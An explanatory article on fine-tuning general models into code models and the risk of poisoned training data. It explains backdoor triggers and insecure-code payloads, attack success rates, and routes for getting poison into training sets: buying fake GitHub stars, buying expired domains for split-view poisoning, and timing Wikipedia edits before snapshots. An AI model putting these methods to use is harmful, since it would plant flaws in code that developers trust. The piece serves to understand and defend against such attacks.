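# Fine-tuning general pre-trained models into specialised code models, and the risk of poisoned training data

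## What are pre-training and fine-tuning, and what does it mean to poison a model?

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. Programmers use one as an autocomplete tool, a chat assistant, or a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands itself. Most teams that want a specialised code model start with a base model, which has already learned from a very large, general collection of text and code, and train it further on a smaller, narrower set of examples. The general training is called pre-training, and the further training is called fine-tuning. Teams do this mainly because it saves most of the cost of building a model from scratch. Much of the fine-tuning material comes from public sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish code. Someone who gets altered examples into that material may be able to change what the finished model suggests. Researchers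 call this data poisoning.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. It is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the Python fragment `for i in`, a model might give `range` a probability of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 over thousands of other tokens. To write code, the software around the model picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because the choice is random, one prompt can produce many different suggestions.

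What the function computes depends on its weights (also called parameters), adjustable numbers of which current models have billions. Training sets them. At each position in a training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and takes minus the logarithm of it. This is the cross-entropy loss. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the penalty grows steeply as the model gives the real continuation less of a chance. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text. For a whole sequence of tokens the loss is

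$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $t_{<j}$ for everything before it. The factor $m_j$ is a switch: 1 if the token counts towards the loss, 0 if it serves only as context. In ordinary pre-training the switch is 1 everywhere. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the code is correct or safe. The token that follows is the right answer simply because it follows.

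### From general text to Python: the CodeGen family

The CodeGen models are a clear example of the whole chain. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues built them at the software company Salesforce and released them to the public (*CodeGen*, 2022). They trained each size of model on three datasets in turn, starting each stage from the weights produced by the previous one.

| Model | Starting point | Training data | Tokens in the data | HumanEval, first try |
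|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | random weights | The Pile: mostly English text, 7.6% code | 354.7 billion of text, 31.6 billion of code | 14.24% |
| CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-NL | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python | about 119 billion | 18.32% |
| CodeGen-Mono | CodeGen-Multi | Python only | 71.7 billion | 29.28% |

The last column is for the largest size, with 16.1 billion weights. HumanEval is a test of 164 hand-written Python problems, and a model solves one only if its program passes all the test cases. The score for the smallest size, with 350 million weights, rose from 2.12% to 6.67% and then to 12.76%, close to that of a general model 46 times as large. Narrower data may not explain the whole gain, because each later model had also had more training in total (350,000 update steps in the first stage and 150,000 in each of the others). Nijkamp and colleagues did not train the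 general model on general text for the same number of extra steps. They attribute the gain to the growing amount of Python, which seems reasonable.

Automatic filters alone selected the Python files, removing exact duplicates, files with overlong lines and files made up almost entirely of digits. This cut the raw material from 5,558 gibibytes to 217.

CodeGen also shows that "base model" is a relative term. CodeGen-Multi is a fine-tuned version of CodeGen-NL and the base model for CodeGen-Mono. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early study of poisoned code suggestions, also used CodeGen-Multi as a base model and fine-tuned it on its own set of Python files, some of them poisoned.

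### What a fine-tuning set contains

The later CodeGen stages are the simplest form of fine-tuning, which is continued training on code files with the same loss on every token. This training can be very large. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a general base model further on trillions of tokens, about 600 billion of them from whole code repositories. Developers often call a stage this large mid-training or continued pre-training, and where pre-training ends is a matter of convention.

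Training on files alone does not make a model follow requests reliably, so teams also train it on pairs of an instruction and an answer, such as a question in English and the database query that answers it. The switch $m_j$ is now 0 for the instruction and 1 for the answer, so the model learns to produce the answer given the instruction.

Coding agents can also be trained on a third kind of material, recorded sessions (trajectories) in which an agent receives a task, runs commands, reads the results and edits files. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) describes a loss computed only on the agent's own turns, with the rest of the transcript used as context. These datasets can be small. *SWE-MeM* (2026) uses 8,728 samples, drawn from 5,867 problems, for a model with 30 billion weights. Teams usually filter the sessions before training. In *From Repositories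 to Training Environments* (2026), the researchers kept sessions that scored above 0.5 on their task, discarded records with clear faults of format or consistency, and used a language model to judge the doubtful ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model has no sample answer to copy. It attempts a task, a program scores the attempt (often by running unit tests, small checks that the code does what it should), and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. The team supplies the tasks and tests, though models may generate the tests. For part of its training, the Qwen team generated several candidate tests per task this way and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most.

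Qwen3-Coder-Next went through all of these forms, so a single product can have several fine-tuning sets behind it, each with its own origin.

### Changing all the weights or adding a few

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it leaves the team with a new model as big as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that is now common. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

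$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is very small. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. OpenAI's GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although running the adapted model still requires the original 350-gigabyte model.

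Prompt tuning leaves all of the model's matrices unchanged. It learns a short sequence of input vectors, which the software places before the user's text as if they were extra tokens. Hu and colleagues found a similar method, prefix tuning, hard to optimise. It also leaves less room for text in the model's input.

These methods leave the base weights unchanged, but they don't check the fine-tuning data, so training fits the added numbers to whatever that data contains.

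### Poisoning, with a toy example

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 10,000 Python files, and a prankster has altered 20 of them. All 20 mention penguins, and each now begins by printing "Ahoy, captain". After fine-tuning, the model completes most programs as it would have without the alterations, but it tends to suggest the greeting when a file mentions penguins.

The 20 files are the poisoned examples. The mention of penguins is the trigger, the feature of an input that sets off the trained behaviour. The greeting is the payload, the output that the attacker wants, which some papers call the "bait". The whole behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is present, is a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload. If a tester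 writes 50 new prompts that mention penguins and 15 of them produce the greeting, the attack success rate is 30%.

Aghakhani and colleagues used the same poisoning rate in their main experiment, with 160 poisoned files out of 80,000. Their payloads replaced safe code with insecure code, and their triggers were ordinary coding situations, such as a function in a web application that builds a page for a visitor. The victim can set off this kind of trigger by doing normal work, without typing an unusual string.

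Aghakhani and colleagues drew 50 suggestions for each of 40 test prompts and reported "attack@k", which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the first $k$ suggestions contains the payload. Success rates need to be read with $k$ in mind because they rise quickly as $k$ increases. If every suggestion independently had a 5% chance of containing the payload, attack@1 would be 5% and attack@10 would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

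A code model can suggest insecure code even before anyone poisons it. The payloads in this study were types of flaw listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue. One was CWE-22, path traversal, in which a program lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder. For 12.5% of the test prompts, the clean base model produced this flaw in at least one of its ten suggestions. It never produced two of the other three flaws. An attack success rate therefore means little until one subtracts, at least roughly, the rate at which the clean model produces the same flaw.

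Model poisoning is closely related to data poisoning, but the attacker changes the weights directly, for example by publishing a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) for others to download. Both methods can produce the same backdoor. Aghakhani and colleagues cite earlier work of each kind on natural language. One group edited a model's parameters so that certain phrases made it produce offensive text, and another got comparable results in machine translation by altering only the training data. A data poisoner never touches the model, because the backdoor is created when the victim trains it on the poisoned data, which the victim could in principle inspect. A model poisoner may well use poisoned data too, but does so in private, and the victim receives only the resulting weights, without the training examples.

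### Who takes part

Four parties are involved in a specialised code model: the maker of the base model, the suppliers of data, the team that fine-tunes the model, and the developer who uses the result. Composer 2, the model behind the Cursor code editor, is a current example in which different companies fill these roles. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers compared candidates and chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. They continued its training on a mix of mostly code, added a short phase on targeted coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may drop Chinese models.

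It can be hard for users of a finished product to identify who made the base model. In the United States, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were arguing against Chinese models, but this is true of any model whose weights are public.

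Data suppliers are the most varied group. They include programmers who put code on GitHub without intending it to train a model, and people who publish ready-made training sets. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a blend of public instruction data and the developers' own, and *CODESKILL* (2026) used agent sessions downloaded in part from a public collection. A supplier can also be another model. Qwen3-Coder-Next learned from sessions that a larger Qwen model had generated, so one company made the base model, fine-tuned it and supplied part of the data.

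Only the fine-tuning team can see the whole fine-tuning set, while the developer who uses the model sees only its suggestions. Aghakhani and colleagues base their threat model, the statement of what an attacker can do, on this arrangement. They assume that the attacker does not know the model's architecture and controls only some of the files the team downloads, and that the developer accepts suggestions with little checking.

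## Why fine-tune a general model instead of training a code model from scratch?

Teams start from a general model because somebody else has usually paid to train it, and because a model that has already learned from general text and code needs fewer specialised examples. Starting from a general model still saves most teams money, but whether it improves the result depends on how much code they have. With enough code, a model trained from scratch may catch up, and some very small models have done better without any pre-training.

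### The price of each kind of training

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) estimates the compute for a training run with a common rule of thumb, about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens the model trains on. For a model with 7 billion weights, pre-training on 2 trillion tokens takes about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. One pass over a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{17}$, or 200,000 times fewer. If a graphics card sustains 50 trillion operations a second (a rough guess for a good consumer card), the fine-tuning pass takes a little over two hours, while pre-training would take about 53 years.

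Small teams can therefore fine-tune on modest hardware. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) fine-tuned three models of about this size, two of them code models, on consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. The fine-tuning method also affects how much computing power is needed. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) recommends LoRA for mid-sized fine-tuning sets and full fine-tuning for large ones.

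Some fine-tuning runs are far larger. For *Code Llama* (2023), Meta took Llama 2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. By the same rule of thumb, this took a quarter as much compute as the pre-training.

### How much Python is pre-training worth?

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much less Python data a model needs if it is first trained on general text. The OpenAI study used 24 billion characters of text and models of up to roughly a billion weights, both tiny by today's standards. The exact numbers are out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

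"Scaling Laws for Transfer" compares three sets of models. The first was trained on Python alone, the second on general text and then Python, and the third on an equal mix of text and other programming languages and then Python. The paper varies model size and the amount of Python within each set, and measures cross-entropy loss on held-out Python files.

Their unit is the effective data transferred, $D_T$. This is the extra Python, in characters, that a model of the same size without pre-training would have needed to reach the same loss. They give the example of a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. For this model $D_T$ was about 1,000 times the real data. Across their experiments they found a simple relation:

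$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set, also in characters, and $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that represent tokens and their positions. For models pre-trained on text, the best fit was $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with one billion weights and 10 million characters of Python. Then $N^{0.38}$ is about 2,630 and $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 18.2, so

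$$D_T \approx 1.9 \times 10^4 \times 18.2 \times 2{,}630 \approx 9.1 \times 10^8$$

Pre-training was worth about 910 million extra characters ($D_T$). Adding the 10 million real characters gives 920 million, or 92 times what the team collected. With 1 billion characters of real Python, $D_T$ rises only to about 2.1 billion, so the total is 3.1 times the real amount. The table gives this ratio of total to real data for both kinds of pre-training. For pre-training on the mix of text and other code, the fitted values were $k = 2.1 \times 10^5$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, with the same $\beta$.

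| Real Python (characters) | Total effective data, text first | Total effective data, text and other code first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 92 times | 260 times |
| 100 million | 15 times | 33 times |
| 1 billion | 3.1 times | 5.0 times |

The multiple falls quickly because $\alpha$ is so small that a hundred times as much Python raises $D_T$ by a factor of only 2.3. Pre-training therefore matters most to a team with little data, and it also lets such a team benefit from a larger model. When Hernandez and colleagues held a small amount of Python fixed, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained ones continued to improve. According to their fit, making the model ten times as large raises $D_T$ about as much as collecting a hundred times as much Python.

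The formula applies only where Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the data needed to bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best possible performance, and above this the formula no longer fits. The bottom row of the table is probably near or past that limit, because $D_T$ is only about twice $D_F$ there and should be much larger when data is scarce. The formula is also imprecise within its range. For the model with 40 million weights, it gives a $D_T$ of about 475 times the real data, while the measured value was about 1,000 times, so the 92 above may well be off by a factor of two.

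To test whether stray Python in the general text explained the result, the team added Python to the pre-training text, making up 0.3% of the total. This was the amount that would have accounted for what their larger models could already do. If stray Python were the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the text itself.

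### Where the benefit ends

Pre-training sometimes made models worse. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than about 100 million characters of Python, their smallest models, with about a million weights, performed better when trained from scratch. Small pre-trained models failed to catch up even when given 10 or 100 times the data at which a model of that size stops improving much. The team called this "ossification", meaning that pre-training leaves the weights in a state that later training cannot fully change. They thought that better tuning might fix the problem and that large models might behave differently, but they tested neither idea.

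Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the comparison with far more data. They trained Codex, a forerunner of the models behind GitHub Copilot, on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They expected fine-tuning GPT-3 models to work better than training from scratch, because their test prompts were in English. They saw no improvement in the final result, "possibly because the fine-tuning dataset is so large". The pre-trained models did converge faster, so the team used them.

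This fits the 2021 formula surprisingly well. For 12 billion weights and roughly $10^{11}$ characters of Python, the formula gives a $D_T$ of only about a tenth of the real data. These sizes are far outside the range in which anyone has checked the formula, so the agreement is only suggestive. Codex also shows why the training on code was needed, since the version with 12 billion weights solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems at the first try and a GPT model of the same size solved none.

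The Code Llama team got a more favourable result for pre-training. They trained a second model with 7 billion weights from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. Its final loss matched the loss Code Llama had reached about halfway through training, 240 billion tokens earlier. The benefit of pre-training therefore lasted through 500 billion tokens of further training, perhaps because Llama 2 had already seen 80 billion tokens of code. However, Llama 2's pre-training took 2 trillion tokens, which would not be worth doing just to save 240 billion on a code model. Fine-tuning makes sense because the base model already exists and has other uses.

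General text can also get in the way when it is mixed with the code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code alone, with between 0.2 and 3.8 billion weights, then repeated the whole set with 30% general text and again with 70%. The text helped very small models that had little code. In the fitted curves for a model of 0.94 billion weights, pure code gave a lower loss at every amount of data. The comparison counted only code tokens, so the mixed runs did worse even though they had the same amount of code plus the text. The loss was measured on code, though, so it doesn't show how well a model understands a request in English. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a model trained only on code predicted C better than any other model it tested, including Codex, but that a model trained on text and code did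 better in some other languages.

Luo and colleagues also found that code needs more data per weight than ordinary text does. At one fixed computing budget, a model trained on 150 tokens per weight beat models trained on 20 (the usual recommendation for text) and 424. A team that starts from scratch therefore needs a great deal of code, and less common programming languages may not have enough. Code in other languages can make up the shortfall. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, compared two ways of using 128 billion training tokens: training on 64 billion tokens of one language twice, or training on them once and adding 64 billion tokens of a second language. Adding the second language improved results considerably for most of the rarer languages.

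More pre-training does not always make a better starting point either. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. After the same kind of instruction training, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version stopped at 2.3 trillion. They found that longer pre-training makes the weights more sensitive to any later change. This resembles ossification, but the mechanism they describe is nearly the opposite, because the weights move too easily and the model loses what it had learned.

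### Later versions of the transfer law

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pre-training, because Hernandez and colleagues did not vary it. Barnett, at the research group Epoch AI, did. He took 15 saved checkpoints from the pre-training of one model with 2.8 billion weights, fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets, and fitted a formula from earlier work on images:

$$L = (A p^{-a} + G) f^{-b} + E$$

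$L$ is the loss on the new material, $p$ is the number of pre-training steps, and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how much fine-tuning data one adds, and $G$ is the "transfer gap". More pre-training shrinks the term $A p^{-a}$ towards zero but doesn't change $G$, whose effect only more fine-tuning data can reduce.

For a set of invented biographies from a fictional universe, Barnett's fit gave a gap of $G = 2.57$. By the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, the pre-training term had shrunk to about 0.05, so further pre-training could hardly help and new examples would help more. For recent mathematics papers, the gap was only 0.17. The genome of a house cat had a smaller gap (0.55) than a statistics textbook (1.31). Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure to learn, so a small gap does not prove that two kinds of data are alike.

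None of the five datasets was code, and Barnett did not vary model size. His formula offers a reason for the pattern in the 2021 results but no numbers that a code team could use. The exponents do not carry over between fields. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 law to models of heart signals and found that the exponent for model size was negative on all six tasks. The smaller pre-trained models saved the most data, the opposite of the result for Python.

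*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, challenges current practice more directly. It argues that a team should mix its specialised data into pre-training as well as fine-tune on it afterwards. The researchers pre-trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of web text. In some runs, they replaced up to 5% of that text with repeated passes over 300 million tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs. After fine-tuning, the models with this early exposure reached the same loss as the others with 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens. On proofs, a model with early exposure and 1 billion weights beat an ordinary one with 3 billion. On chemistry, the smaller model closed only 23% of the gap to the larger one.

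The smaller model costs more to make but less to run. The DatologyAI team estimates that the extra cost is recovered after the model has processed about a trillion tokens for its users. Few in-house tools will be used that much. The benefit was also smallest where the special data most resembled the general data, and current base models have already been trained on a lot of Python and JavaScript. The argument probably applies best to a company with a lot of code in a rare or private language.

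### What teams build on in 2025 and 2026

Most publicly shared fine-tuned models now start from a Chinese base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. The share of new derivatives (fine-tuned versions and other adaptations) built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family alone went from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. February may have been an unusually good month for Qwen, which released a new series then. Lambert and Brand put its steady share since May 2025 at 40% or more.

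These counts cover every kind of use, not just code. They include only models whose uploaders named the base model in a tag, and they leave out models with five downloads or fewer. They also leave out models that companies fine-tune and keep in-house.

A joint inquiry by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party uncovered some of that hidden use. The committees found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, can be freely customised, and perform nearly as well as the best models. They also found that the United States has no open alternative that competes at the same price. The committees want companies to stop using Chinese models, so they had no motive to exaggerate the models' advantages. Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), reports that Airbnb runs customised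 Qwen models for customer support, with one assistant handling roughly 80,000 exchanges a day and a fine-tuned model summarising support cases. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists coding projects among the uses that the committees found at the three companies they examined.

The best-documented code product is Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026. To choose a base model, Cursor's researchers tested each candidate on predicting the company's own code, on programming knowledge, and on tracking a program's state. They also considered how fast it would run. They chose Kimi K2.5, which uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token and so needs much less computation than its size suggests.

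The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes a test of whether further training on code still helps when the base model has already been trained on plenty of it. The researchers gave a smaller Qwen code model three different amounts of further training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss after the training on code scored higher after the reinforcement learning.

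Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not name the base model. A developer then found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's service. "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base," said co-founder Aman Sanger, as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's training for the rest. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which starts from the same checkpoint.

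If these figures are right, starting from an existing model saved Cursor 15 to 25% of the computing. That is a much weaker economic case than a small team has, though Cursor also avoided gathering trillions of tokens and risking a failed pre-training run. The weaker case may help explain why the company then tried training from scratch. *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Cursor announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion weights, pre-trained on over 100,000 graphics processors. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two have since worked together on the Grok models.

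The amount of fine-tuning data varies as widely as the computing power, from SWE-MeM's few thousand agent sessions to the trillions of tokens used for Qwen3-Coder-Next. If an attacker can add only a fixed number of poisoned examples, they will make up a much larger share of the smaller dataset. Experiments are needed to determine whether the number or the share matters more to the attack's success.

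### Prompting and retrieval instead

A team can also adapt a model to its task without changing the model's weights. It can describe the task in the prompt and add a few worked examples, or it can use retrieval, in which software searches the team's code and documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Both methods work with closed models, whose weights outsiders can't download. With retrieval, when a document changes, the next answer can reflect it without retraining.

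The transfer law gives a rough idea of why a few examples in a prompt can do so much. Hernandez and colleagues extended it to a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and to almost no fine-tuning data. They estimated that pre-training on text alone was equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples multiplied this by 2.8. When the pre-training also included other programming languages, the starting value was 4.1 billion characters and the same examples multiplied it by only 1.7. They called the estimate speculative because it goes far beyond their data and treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them. It still plausibly suggests that a small set of ordinary code adds less when the base model has already trained on more code.

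Another alternative is to generate more attempts per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Further fine-tuning on correct, self-contained functions raised the single-attempt score to 37.7%. Generating 100 attempts raised the score more, but it takes 100 times as much computation and requires tests that can identify a working program.

Fine-tuning has the advantage over prompting a general model when a task is narrow and frequent. Suppose each request carries 5,000 tokens of standing instructions and examples. At 50 cents per million input tokens, the price of Composer 2.5 given in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, those tokens cost a quarter of a cent per request. At 80,000 requests a day, that is $200 a day, or $80 at the lower rate for text the provider has stored from earlier requests. A model that has learned the instructions in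 training does not need them in the prompt, and a small fine-tuned model may also replace a large general one. In *CPP-UT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for writing C++ unit tests, a version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) fine-tuned with LoRA beat the original in 77.8% of comparisons, and a fully fine-tuned version won 84.7%. These comparisons were with the same small model before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a strong general model with a good prompt would have done better still.

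Fine-tuning is also a good way to teach a model habits that are hard to put into words, such as when to run the tests or how to use a particular editor's tools. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools its users have. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in May 2026 Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task. A company that cannot send its code to an outside provider has another reason to fine-tune, since it can run an open model on its own machines, although it could use prompting and retrieval there too.

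Retrieval is usually better than fine-tuning for facts that change, such as the functions in an internal library. A model fine-tuned on last year's version of the library may keep suggesting functions that no longer exist. Fine-tuning also ties a team to one base model. When a better one appears, the team has to repeat the training and testing, while a prompt often needs only small changes.

Many products combine training with search. Composer 2, for example, is trained to find and edit code, and it gets current facts about the project by searching the user's codebase and the web.

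## Who can put examples into a fine-tuning set?

Anyone can add material to most of the sources that fine-tuning teams use, by publishing a repository, uploading a dataset or answering a programming question. The usual checks look for low quality or malware, not for code that works but is insecure. Getting a poisoned example into a particular team's training run is harder, because the team has to select it first. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that most poisoning researchers skip this step. They assume that the attacker can alter the training data and then study the effects.

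| Source | Who can write to it | Who usually checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | The owner, and outsiders whose changes the owner accepts | The owner checks outsiders; nobody has to check the owner |
| Datasets on sharing sites | Anyone with an account | The people who download them, if they look |
| Question-and-answer sites | Any registered user | Voters and moderators, mainly for usefulness |
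| Examples written by another model | The team that runs the model | Tests, or a second model acting as judge |
| Recorded agent sessions | Whoever records them, and indirectly the owners of pages and tools the agent uses | Filters that keep successful sessions |
| Contractors | The contractor's staff | The contractor and the customer |
| A company's own code | Employees, and authors of outside code that employees copy in | Colleagues, in code review |
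| User logs | Any user of the product | The company's own filters |

### Public repositories and the market for stars

A repository's owner can change any file in it, while an outsider can propose a change through a pull request, which the owner may reject. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both routes among the attacker's powers, along with posting snippets on developer forums and inflating a repository's popularity. A pull request to a well-known project has to be approved by someone who knows the code. An attacker who starts a new repository avoids that review but then has to get fine-tuning teams to choose the repository.

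Many teams and researchers choose repositories by their stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. For example, *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) drew its Python files from repositories with at least 100 stars. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues found that about 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository in the top 5,000. The threshold is probably higher now that GitHub has grown. Any user can star any repository, so one person with many accounts can raise the count. Schuster and colleagues also found several websites offering stars for sale.

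He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, measured how common fake stars are. They built a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for accounts that star one repository and then do almost nothing else. It also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with each repository getting at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

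StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. Fake accounts also star innocent projects as cover, so the researchers kept only the 18,617 repositories that appeared to have gained from the fraud. Each had at least one month in which it received more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Fake stars also had to exceed a tenth of all the repository's stars. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of repositories that gained 50 or more stars in the month had fake star campaigns.

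These are suspected cases, since only GitHub has the private data that could confirm them, but the evidence is fairly strong. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

Fake GitHub stars are cheap. Hao He and colleagues found sellers charging between $0.10 and $2.00 a star in July 2024. At those prices, 100 stars would cost $10 to $200, and the 600 stars in Schuster's example would cost $60 to $1,200.

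Little of this fraud seems to be aimed at training data. Most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were traps for people who would download and run them. About 84% of the flagged repositories showed less than ten days of activity, so a team that collects code once or twice a year would miss many of them. Someone trying to poison a model would need a repository that survives until the next collection. That may not be difficult, because GitHub has much less reason to act against ordinary-looking code with a few insecure calls than against a malicious download. One repository in the study looked like a machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. About a year later, it still had 175 of its 197 fake stars.

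He and colleagues also found that fake stars attract few real ones. Their effect was about a fifth as large as that of real stars, lasted less than two months and then turned negative. This makes fake stars less useful to a start-up that wants to look popular, but a poisoner needs only a high star count.

Some teams ignore stars. CodeGen's Python files, for example, only had to pass automatic filters, which an attacker's files could do without being popular. But the poisoned files would be a tiny share of such a large collection.

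### Data that changes after the check

An attacker can also poison a dataset after its publisher checks it but before somebody downloads it. Carlini and colleagues studied this attack, which they call split-view poisoning, in ten collections of captioned or labelled images. The publishers distribute lists of web addresses, and each team that uses a collection downloads the images itself, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, for $60.

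To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per collection and logged the requests. They served no pictures, but in six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

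Their other attack targets scheduled snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the permanent snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot this way. They add that editing limits and blocked IP addresses would probably lower the real figure.

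In response, six of the image collections now include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes. Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, in part because websites resize and recompress their pictures. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed saving pages in a random order or adding a waiting period before each snapshot becomes final, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

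None of these collections contained code, but a list of repositories to download later has the same problem, because each owner can change the contents before the download. A fixed copy avoids this. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) used one for its experiments: CodeParrot, about 54 gigabytes of Python collected from GitHub in 2021. But a fixed copy keeps any poison that was in the code when it was collected, even if the owner later repairs the original.

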